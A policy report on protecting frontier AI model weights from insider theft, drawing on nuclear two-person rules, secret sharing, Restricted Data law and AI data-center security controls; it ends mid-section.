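Vetting will not find every spy, so a lab should make sure that no single spy can steal the weights. The government does this for nuclear weapons and its most sensitive encryption keys by requiring two people to act together. It also measures its nuclear material regularly to detect thefts that nobody saw. Two-person rules work well for weights too, but measuring would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

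### Two-person rules for weapons and keys

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the idea as ensuring that no single person has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), each unit marks out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each person must be trained, certified as reliable, assigned to that task and able to spot an incorrect act promptly.

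Some of the Air Force's details would be easy to overlook when designing protection for weights:

- A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they do nothing.
- The people who control entry to a zone can't count as members of the team inside it.
- Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team.
- The staff who store tamper-evident seals can't be the ones who install them.

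The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced this instruction and several related ones.

The equivalent rule for encryption keys is two-person integrity. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) applies it to Top Secret keys. Two authorized people must stay with such a key whenever it is out of storage. The storage container must have two combinations, and no one person may know, change or test both. If padlocks protect the equipment, each must have its own key, and the Navy bans master keys.

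The Navy relaxes the two-person rule where one person could do little harm, which reserves the extra staff for the few items that justify them. It doesn't require two people to guard equipment from which nobody can extract a key. One operator may generate a Top Secret key alone, but outputting it unencrypted takes two people. The rule generally doesn't apply to keys marked Secret or below, and some units are exempt in the field.

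Military personnel who break the Air Force's central rules violate military law. Breaking a lab's two-person rule would not in itself be a crime, so a lab has to rely more on technical barriers.

### Reliability programs and separately held codes

A clearance investigation mainly covers a person's past, while nuclear reliability programs also monitor the person's current condition. A U.S. Department of Defense directive, since replaced by the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), required continual evaluation of everyone involved in nuclear weapon operations. Commanders and medical staff look for changes such as illness, heavy drinking or severe stress, and can take someone off nuclear duty until the problem has passed.

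A lab can adopt the temporary removal more easily than the medical checks, because disability law limits what a private employer may ask. The lab should make removal routine and keep the person on full pay, because a custodian who expects to lose their job over a gambling debt will hide it, which gives a foreign intelligence service something to use against them.

Some nuclear safeguards work even if the people involved ignore the rules. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, permissive action links prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon until they enter an authorized code. A crew can therefore have a weapon without being able to use it. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

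Encryption does a similar job for weights. The engineers who run the storage system can hold the encrypted file while other people control the key. But the weights must stay decrypted while the model runs, so encryption protects only stored copies and copies in transit.

### Actions on weights that should need two people

A lab should require two people for the actions that could release the weights, and let software handle the routine steps.

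| Action | What two people approve | What can stay automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Each transfer of weights out of the enclave, including its size and destination | Saving checkpoints inside the training cluster |
| Decryption | Which machines and which software may receive the key | Sending the key to a machine that proves it meets those conditions |
| Changes to enclave code | Each new version, before anyone signs it | Testing, and installing versions that are already signed |
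| Key recovery | Every use of a backup key | Nothing |

The decryption row is a compromise, because a large service restarts machines too often for two custodians to approve every restart. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips in weight enclaves to prove their identity and configuration cryptographically, so a key server could check each machine without human help. Two people would then need to approve only changes to the conditions for releasing the key.

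This makes code changes as sensitive as exports. Anyone who could change an approved program without a second person's approval could make it send out the weights once it received the key. The second person also has to understand the code. Otherwise, their review offers no more protection than the digital escorts who couldn't follow what Microsoft's engineers in China were doing.

The SL5 overlay also applies the two-person rule to rooms. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone, and the lab must log everything that escorted visitors do. NIST's commentary on dual authorization adds that organizations should consider rotating the duty to make it harder for two people to plan a theft together.

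### Splitting a key among custodians

Thiergart and colleagues would let labs enforce dual authorization either with approval software or by cryptographically splitting a key so that no one person knows it. If a lab gave half the key to each of two people, it would lose access to the weights if either half went missing. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this by dividing a key into *n* shares, any *k* of which can rebuild it.

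The 2-of-3 version uses a straight line. The secret *s* is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and the slope *a* is a random number:

f(x) = s + ax

Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope is 5. The three custodians receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17, f(3) = 22

Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can find the secret. The first and third would calculate:

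slope = (22 − 12) ÷ (3 − 1) = 5

secret = 12 − 5 = 7

One custodian has only a single point, and lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the secret. With the small prime 17, the shares would be 12, 0 and 5, and every secret from 0 to 16 would be equally likely to someone holding just one of them.

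To require more people, the lab uses a curve with more random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

It takes *k* points to determine this curve, and *k* − 1 points reveal nothing about *s*.

Each share is about as large as the secret, so it makes sense to split the 32-byte key instead of the terabyte of weights. The key is most exposed when someone creates or recombines the shares, because the whole key is then in one place. Both steps should happen inside a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them.

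A custodian who leaves may keep a copy of their share. Issuing new shares of the same key doesn't cancel the old ones, so two former custodians could still combine theirs to rebuild the key. The Navy changes a combination when someone who knows it no longer needs access, unless other controls keep that person from the lock. A lab should likewise create a new key and encrypt the weights again when a custodian leaves.

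### What an approval screen leaves to one administrator

Approval software is a simpler way to require two people. It grants an employee access after a colleague approves the request. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system for model weights. The employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights, and the security team has less access to monitor.

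But someone has to administer the software. If the approval screen is the only barrier, that person may be able to get around it alone.

| What the administrator tries | With an approval screen alone | With a split key in a hardware module |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second account they control as an approver | Works | Fails if the module requires existing custodians to approve new ones |
| Resetting a colleague's login to approve their own request | Works | Fails without the colleague's share |
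| Giving themselves access directly in the storage system | Works | Yields only encrypted files |
| Deleting the record afterwards | Works if they also run the logs | Fails if another team collects the module's log |
| Reading the memory of a machine that is running the model | Works | Still works, unless the chip hides its memory from the host computer |

The Air Force's rule about entry controllers addresses the same weakness. A lab should not count anyone who runs the access system as one of the two people. It should also require two people to change the system's rules.

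The security standard Anthropic was meeting in May 2025 covered criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders. It excluded sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These people use the approval system, which probably makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim to be secure against them. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do.

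The company applied similar checks to code. It required extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, with its model Claude helping review routine changes. Partners that host its models must have multi-party code review and approval controls for deploying them. The SL5 overlay of March 2026, which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape, goes further because it treats insiders working for a state as part of the threat.

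### How much a second person helps

Take the earlier example of 20 people with access, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. If any of these custodians can export the weights alone, the lab's risk is 18.2%. If two must cooperate, it fails only when at least two are corrupt:

1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) = 1.7%

Requiring a second person therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 11. Requiring a third would cut it to 0.1% but add more delay. Keeping the two-person rule and going from 20 custodians to six would cut it to 0.15%.

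The 1.7% figure assumes that custodians go bad independently, that approvers check what they approve, and that nobody can bypass the rule. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One custodian can act alone | 18.2% |
| Two must agree, and all the assumptions hold | 1.7% |
| A thief who has one custodian gets a second in 30% of cases | 5.5% |
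| An honest approver accepts a bad request 20% of the time | 5.0% |
| The same, but the thief can ask five approvers | 12.8% |
| Five administrators can each bypass the rule | 6.5% |

If recruiting one custodian doesn't make recruiting another more likely, a thief who has recruited one will also have a second about 9% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because the first recruit knows which colleagues are unhappy or in debt. Couples and close friends may also agree to help the thief together. A lab can reduce these risks by drawing the two people from different teams and having software choose the approver at random.

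The most common problem is probably that people approve requests out of habit. Someone who receives 30 requests a day, all legitimate, will soon stop reading them. If a refusal has no consequences, the requester can just try someone else, and the fifth row shows how quickly habitual approval then undermines the rule. The lab should report every refusal to the security team and occasionally send fake requests to see who approves them. Keeping the list of two-person actions short also helps.

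In the last row, the administrators create more risk than all 20 custodians. A single login service that can reset every custodian's account has the same effect as the master keys the Navy bans.

### Emergency access

The Air Force allows exceptions when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, though war exercises don't qualify. In the Navy, a commanding officer can order someone to open a key container in an emergency, with at least two people present. The official who opens it must report this afterwards. Those responsible for the container immediately take a complete inventory and change the combinations as soon as possible. The Navy keeps the combinations in sealed envelopes and checks the envelopes for tampering at least monthly.

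Most emergencies involving weights call for closing access quickly. One person should be able to cut an enclave's connection or stop the release of keys, but restoring either should take two people. A false alarm would interrupt the service, but an interruption is much easier to repair than a theft.

The harder case is when the lab needs a backup key and can't reach the custodians. Suppose each custodian is available at short notice 90% of the time and has the same 1% chance of being corrupt.

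| Shares needed | Chance that enough custodians are available | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.10% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |

On these assumptions, 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 on both counts, so a lab with enough trusted people should prefer it. The shares should be in different buildings, because if all five are in one safe, whoever can open the safe has the key. After any emergency use, the lab should replace the backup key and review everything done with it.

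### Why an inventory cannot reveal a copy

Plants that handle uranium or plutonium regularly stop to measure what they have. They compare the result with their records:

inventory difference = (opening inventory + receipts) − (shipments + closing inventory)

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20, ships 30 and then measures 89.8, the difference between its records and its measurement is 0.2 kilograms. Some difference is normal because instruments are imperfect and material sticks inside pipes, so staff compare it with the error they expect. If the expected error is about 0.3 kilograms, a difference of 0.2 is not alarming, but a difference of 2 would call for an investigation.

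The method can reveal a theft even if every guard was bribed and every camera was off, because the stolen material will be missing when the inventory is measured. A thief can still keep the loss within the measurement error by taking a little at a time.

Even a perfect inventory won't show that someone has stolen a model's weights by copying them. A lab with 40 copies before the theft will still have 40 afterwards, and each will match its checksum, a short code calculated from a file to detect changes. The concern is unrecorded copies, some of which will be on machines the lab can't inspect.

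### Records that can take the inventory's place

A lab can instead keep records of what a thief would have to use or do. The first record is a register of authorized copies, with the location, purpose, owner and planned deletion date of each. The lab can then scan its storage regularly to find copies that aren't on the register, such as a checkpoint an engineer forgot to delete. The register is most useful if every copy has its own encryption key, because the lab can then tell from the key log which copy someone opened.

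That log is the second record. If it lists 412 key releases in a week and the lab can match only 410 to approved work or machine restarts, the lab has two to investigate. But reading the weights from a machine that received the key legitimately doesn't add an entry.

Measuring outgoing traffic helps to cover this gap, and is the closest equivalent to weighing plutonium. Thiergart and colleagues suggest bandwidth accounting alongside the hardware cap on each enclave. A lab could calculate a balance every month:

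unexplained traffic = data that left the enclave − approved output

Suppose a counter on the connection records 280 gigabytes, but the approved output totals only 150. The unexplained 130 gigabytes would be enough to hold a trillion-parameter model compressed to 1 bit per parameter. Network overhead will cause small gaps, much as imperfect scales do at a nuclear plant. Comparing the totals won't detect weights hidden inside approved answers or carried out of the building on a drive.

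The lab therefore needs to track its drives too. Each drive should have a serial number and a named holder, and two people should sign whenever it changes hands. Ordinary counting works for drives because, unlike files, they go missing when someone steals them. The team that keeps the records should be separate from the team that handles the drives, as the Air Force requires for its seals.

The last record covers destruction. The Navy generally gives users 12 hours to destroy a key after a new one replaces it, or until they next open the container if nobody is on watch. A lab can set similar deadlines for old checkpoints and have two people witness the destruction. Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including any the lab has forgotten, as long as nobody has kept a copy of the key. But a certificate that a drive was shredded doesn't show that nobody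 copied it first, so before signing, the witnesses should check who held the drive and when its key was last used.

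## Giving secrecy the force of law

An engineer who breaks a lab's two-person rule may lose their job. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, someone who gives a nuclear weapon design to a foreign government can go to prison for life. Unlike ordinary classification, the Act also covers information that private individuals discover on their own. Some researchers think Congress should protect AI in a similar way.

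### What the Act makes secret

The Act calls its secrets Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which contains the Energy Department's rules for applying the Act, defines them as all data on three subjects, unless officials have released the data or moved it to another category:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
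- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who created the information or who paid for it. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's classification director has reviewed it. If someone produced it privately, without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can decide whether it is Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing.

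Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work, and the Act made it illegal to distribute.

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | A president's executive order | An act of Congress |
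| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's |
| When secrecy begins | When an official classifies the information | When someone creates it |
| When secrecy ends | On a date or event set in advance, unless officials extend it | When officials decide that publication is safe enough |

Access to Restricted Data generally requires an Energy Department clearance and a need to know. The department's Q clearance involves about the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and its L clearance about the same as a Secret clearance.

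Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, sharing or acquiring Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation carries up to life in prison. Someone who shares it without that intent, but with reason to believe it will have that effect, faces up to ten years. Congress removed the death penalty for these offenses in 1969.

Prosecutors rarely use these provisions, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. In 2008 they accused Ben-Ami Kadish, an American, of giving an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data. They charged him with espionage rather than with violating these provisions, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025).

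The department can release Restricted Data once it decides that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Information mainly about the military use of weapons can move to another category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The U.S. Code also allows officials to move information back if the national interest requires it. A leak doesn't end the secrecy, and under an earlier edition of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), people with access could not confirm whether a published claim was accurate.

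### Compartments and the spies inside them

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government required it. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other scientists in the United States started withholding papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. Mark and Scher recount that German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding the graphite result may therefore have set back the German program.

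The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept most of its more than 100,000 workers ignorant of its purpose. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, women adjusted dials on uranium-separation machines without knowing what the machines did. But the scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to combine results from many fields, so the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where they could discuss one another's work.

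At least three people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, helped calculate how the plutonium bomb would implode, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also supplied details, so Soviet scientists could check one source against another. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway has estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information.

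The compartments worked for people who needed only one piece of the design, but they could not stop Fuchs, whose job required him to understand how the pieces fitted together. British officials had vetted him, and the Americans accepted their judgment. In his 1950 confession, Fuchs said he kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which helps explain why colleagues noticed so little.

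### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

American courts presume that such an order, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A test from that case requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

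Judge Robert Warren decided that the government had met the test and issued a preliminary injunction in March. Unlike in the Pentagon Papers case, a statute expressly authorized him to issue one. The government acknowledged that much of the science was public, but argued that it was dangerous to explain together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson). Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that allowing publication, if that were the mistake, could contribute to a nuclear war that would destroy everyone's rights.

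The appeals court never ruled on whether Warren was right. In September a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons, that described much the same design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make a private person's discoveries secret.

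The injunction lasted six months and became pointless almost as soon as someone else published. An order against releasing model weights would have the same weakness, because a court can restrain a lab or magazine that obeys it but cannot recall a file that an anonymous user has put online.

### Private enrichment technology

The Act has had more lasting effects on companies that enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, ended private American research on gas centrifuges because it feared the technology would spread.

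In 2001 the department classified parts of a laser enrichment process developed by the Australian company Silex, the only publicly known case in which it has used the Act to classify purely private work. Silex still licensed the process to American partners, who could employ cleared staff and build secure facilities. This is encouraging for a lab that wants to sell a model whose weights are secret. But an enrichment plant sells ordinary nuclear fuel to a few customers who don't need to see its machines, while a lab may have millions of users sending instructions to the protected system itself.

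### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy provided. The name referred to the unknown "Nth" country that might be next to get the bomb. The laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from open sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

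The physicists chose a plutonium design because a uranium bomb seemed too easy to be a real test. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts sent back the result it would probably have produced. After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design that the experts judged credible.

The experiment shows that two capable people could rediscover the basic principles of a bomb, but not that they could have built one. They had a national laboratory's library and reliable test results, and they did not have to make plutonium, which is by far the hardest part. They also knew from the start that such a bomb was possible, as any rival would have known after August 1945. Secrecy about the design may have slowed countries with weaker scientists, but control over plutonium and enriched uranium probably did more.

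### When weights might already be covered

If a model has learned how to design nuclear weapons, its weights may already fall under the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson argue that an openly released model could be "born secret" if the public can retrieve weapons design information from it. If the model stays on the lab's servers, filters can block dangerous answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. No court has decided either question.

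This would be a poor way to protect a whole frontier model. A lab could escape the rule by removing the nuclear information, even if the model remained very good at attacking computer networks. If the department did classify the weights, most of the lab's engineers would probably lack the clearances to keep working on them. A lab should ask the department to test a model for nuclear information before the lab releases it.

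### The argument for a new category

Jason Ross Arnold's proposal to treat high-risk models as state secrets would go much further. An argument for making weights secret by law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, has four premises:

1. Theft of the most capable models could cause grave harm, for example by giving a hostile state better tools for attacking infrastructure.
2. Few companies can produce such models, so a law could reach all of them.
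3. Nobody can undo the copying of a file, so protection has to begin when the weights first exist, before an official has time to review them.
4. Labs will spend too little on security because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

By this argument, Congress should make these weights secret from their creation, whoever owns them. Each premise has some truth, but together they make a much stronger case for a duty to guard the weights than for copying the nuclear secrecy rules.

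### Grave harm and free speech

A law against stealing weights would raise few free speech problems, but it would raise more if Congress also forbade a lab to publish its own model or a researcher to publish a method.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court protected the source code, which programmers read and discuss, but did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think model weights are closer to object code, because people do not exchange ideas by discussing trillions of numbers. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, teach and debate. Both predictions are uncertain because the Bernstein ruling is not binding precedent.

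Even if courts treated releasing weights as speech, a licensing law could survive. Mark and Scher say it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A law that classified research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. In the *Progressive* case, the government had direct evidence of what nuclear bombs could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI.

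Tests of a particular model's abilities would be better evidence than forecasts about AI in general. But the labs run most of these tests themselves, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that a lab's public warnings about nuclear risks could help show that it had reason to expect harm. A badly drafted law could therefore discourage labs from testing their models or publishing the results. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the tests and protecting labs that report the results honestly.

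### Few producers, rivals abroad and open weights

The premise that few companies can make a dangerous model may be true only for a short time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months:

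computing power needed after *t* months = original amount × (1/2)^(t/8)

If the trend continued, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million after one year, $12.5 million after two and $1.6 million after four. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Secrecy for weights should therefore have an expiry date, unlike secrecy for bomb designs, which can stay dangerous for decades.

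The trend also makes it hard to define which models the law covers. A physicist can immediately recognize the subjects named in the Atomic Energy Act, but a lab may not know what a model can do until after training. Congress could use a threshold of computing power, which the lab knows in advance, but a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models that need less. An agency could update the threshold, but Mark and Scher calculate that an ordinary major rule can take up to 90 days in White House review, 60 days for public comment and another 90 days in final review. The computing power needed would have halved again during those eight months, so Congress would have to let the agency act faster.

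American law also can't stop foreign labs from building similar models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public reports suggest that it trained them with about a tenth of the computing power. Denying a rival the newest American model still preserves a lead, as defenders of secrecy can reasonably argue, but only until the rival catches up. If a rival is eight months behind, keeping a model secret for ten years gains much less than ten years of advantage.

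There is little reason to keep a model's weights secret once anyone has openly released an equally capable model. Under the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials cannot classify new information that has been widely published if they have already declassified its subject. A law on weights could likewise stop covering a model when an equally dangerous one is freely available. Someone would have to judge whether the two were equivalent, since a model can match another on general tests and be much less capable of cyberattacks.

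### Copying, incentives and outside scrutiny

Copying is irreversible, which is a good reason to protect weights from the start of training. But making them "born secret" would not in itself prevent copying. The penalties for Restricted Data mostly punish people who communicate or acquire it, and an American court may never be able to try a foreign hacker. Locks, network limits and two-person rules make weights harder to copy, so a law to protect weights would need to require them.

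Labs' weak incentive to spend on security is also a reason to require them to protect weights, or for the government to pay part of the cost. The government could do either without owning the secret or deciding who may discuss how the model works. Under a security rule, a lab could still publish research and let outsiders test its model, as long as they couldn't copy it.

That freedom is valuable because officials can use secrecy to hide mistakes. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to classify documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Secrecy around AI could similarly hide a model's dangerous behavior or a lab's poor security from people able to fix the problem.

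Outside experts could get clearances and inspect a model in a secure room. This would help, but the agency or lab that chose the experts could exclude its critics. A better safeguard would be to classify only the weight files and keys, and to leave test results and accident reports unclassified unless they would help an attacker. The Atomic Energy Act encourages publishing scientific information so that people can criticize it, although officials decide how much to release.

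### Weights and algorithmic insights

Weights differ from the ideas researchers use to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these ideas algorithmic insights and define them as new techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers help train it. Someone who stole that method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

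The lab can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are also found in code, slides, messages and people's memories, and an important one may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in a RAND workshop said that a valuable insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They thought spying through people was the most serious threat.

| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights | Nuclear weapon design |
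|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | A large file on servers | Code, documents and memories | Drawings, documents and memories |
| What a thief must take | Often hundreds of gigabytes | Sometimes a few sentences | Sketches and key measurements |
| What the thief gains | A working model, given enough chips | Better future models, given chips, data and skilled staff | A bomb, given plutonium or enriched uranium |
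| Whether others can find it independently | They can train a similar model | Often | Yes, at least for a basic design |

Insights therefore resemble nuclear design knowledge much more closely than weights do. A law like the Atomic Energy Act suits secrets that people can carry in their heads, because walls and bandwidth caps can't contain such secrets. But the Nth Country Experiment suggests that the law might not protect them for long. Rival researchers may find the same insight, and sometimes a public product gives them a strong hint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders could easily observe and copy the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

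The comparison also has limits, because a country with a stolen bomb design may need years to produce the plutonium, while a rival lab that already has thousands of chips could try a stolen training method the same day. Keeping a training method secret may delay rivals for less time than keeping a bomb design secret, but a leak may do harm sooner.

RAND's five levels for insights show how intrusive protection would become:

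- The first level relies on basic digital security, and the second adds informal sharing on a need-to-know basis.
- The third introduces formal compartments with authorization lists and code words. Staff also sign separate nondisclosure agreements for each compartment.
- The fourth uses encryption to separate compartments and restricts foreign travel and remote work.
- The fifth forbids anyone to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. It also calls for cleared staff and living quarters on site.

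The fifth level would be much like wartime Los Alamos, where staff lived behind a fence and censors read their mail, yet Fuchs still leaked the bomb's design. A strict rule against belonging to two compartments might have limited what he knew, but it might also have delayed the bomb, since someone had to combine the results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see the same problem in AI research and warn that the top levels may need government help.

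Legal secrecy would therefore be easiest to defend in court for weights, although a lab can guard those without it. It would add the most protection for insights, but courts would be less likely to uphold it there. Congress should start with weights. Labs can still compartmentalize their most valuable insights and bind their staff by contract, neither of which makes independent discovery a crime.

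### Lighter legal tools

Existing laws already forbid some of the conduct that a new category would cover. The maximum prison terms below apply to individuals.

| Tool | What it covers | Maximum prison term | Main gap for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | 2 years | Labs have no need to patent weights |
| Trade secret law | Valuable secrets that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect | 10 years, or 15 if the theft would benefit a foreign government | It acts mainly after a theft |
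| Espionage Act | Information relating to the national defense | 10 years, or life for helping a foreign government; death in some cases | Probably excludes a private lab's commercial weights |
| Export controls | Transfers of controlled technology to foreign countries or people | 20 years | They restrict transfers but do not set a general standard for guarding files |

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if an agency believes publication would harm national security. The office reviews each order yearly, and the applicant can seek compensation. A secrecy law for model weights could copy both features, since such a law might greatly reduce the value of a lab's property. Mark and Scher say the Constitution may require payment when the government restricts a model's release.

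Trade secret law probably covers the weights of most closed models today. It also suits insights better than the other tools do, because it punishes theft but lets rivals make the same discoveries themselves. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI infrastructure. The conviction may deter other insiders, but it came years after he copied the files.

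Courts have generally limited the Espionage Act to defense information that the government keeps closely held. That would exclude most commercial weights unless they contained government secrets.

Export controls can apply to private technology without a finding that the government owns it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most capable models, but it said in May that it would rescind the rule. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the department's June 2026 order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Lawyers still debate whether using a model on a company's servers counts as an export. Just Security points out that foreign users could get controlled technical information from a model's answers without obtaining the weights, and that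 the export rules were designed for discrete transfers.

None of these laws gives labs a detailed duty to protect weights. Trade secret law comes closest, but the "reasonable" steps it calls for may fall far short of what would stop a foreign intelligence service. Congress could require specific protections for the most capable models and make it a crime to copy their weights without authorization. It could let the duty expire after two years unless an agency showed the model was still unusually dangerous, and it could leave the underlying research open.

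## Adapting the controls to training clusters, inference fleets and AI agents

A law requiring labs to protect weights would have to specify measures that work in an AI data center, but existing standards assume a more conventional one. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, with the design of a data center that one company uses only to train frontier models. It concluded that many of the controls still apply but that several assumptions behind them do not hold. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, likewise found no established standards specifically for securing AI data centers.

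NIST has a finished overlay for supercomputers, which resemble training clusters. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 controls to avoid slowing the machines too much. But the overlay starts from the Moderate baseline, which is too weak for frontier weights. The Foundation recommends starting from the High baseline and recording where a cluster needs compensating controls.

The first six rows of the table are based on gaps the Foundation identified. Its analysis leaves out data centers that run models for customers, so this report adds the last row.

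| Assumption | What is different in an AI cluster | Compensating measure |
|---|---|---|
| Devices at the network's edge can inspect the important traffic | Most traffic moves between chips inside the cluster | Control what runs in the cluster and guard its edge |
| Management tools are a side issue | Management controllers can reach every server | Put them on a separate network and limit what one command can change |
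| A backup is only a means of recovery | A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model | Encrypt and sign checkpoints, and keep few of them |
| Staff can watch activity closely and cheaply shut a system down | There is too much data to inspect, and stopping wastes costly computing time | Agree in advance who can stop a run |
| Buyers can choose among hardware suppliers | A few firms make the chips | Test samples and make demands jointly with other buyers |
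| Attacks come mainly over the network | States may also exploit radio signals and building equipment | Shield the racks and protect power and cooling controls |
| Sensitive files are in a few places | Copies serving customers are in many data centers | Give keys only to chips that prove what they are running |

### Traffic between chips

Training spreads a model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. On NVIDIA's newest platform, Rubin, the links between chips in a rack carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each chip, or about 29 terabits. If a firewall could inspect 1 terabit per second, which would be very fast, the lab would need 29 of them for each chip, and a rack holds 72 chips. Even a fast enough firewall would add delay, and because the chips wait for one another, one slow link can hold up many of them.

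Traffic between racks is also hard to monitor. Many clusters let one machine read or write another's memory directly, bypassing the operating system and the security software that runs on it.

A lab can accept uninspected traffic inside a cluster if it controls everything around that traffic. It can allow only signed code, confine each job to its own chips and cap how much data leaves the enclave. Measuring the volume of data is also much easier than inspecting its contents. Training follows a regular pattern, so a chip that sends its whole memory to a storage server between scheduled checkpoints should stand out.

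Some of this control can move to a separate processor that a compromised server cannot easily reconfigure. According to StorageReview, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 handles networking and security for Rubin systems and provides a single point for isolating parts of a cluster. That point would need strict protection, because anyone who controlled it could remove the isolation.

### Management controllers

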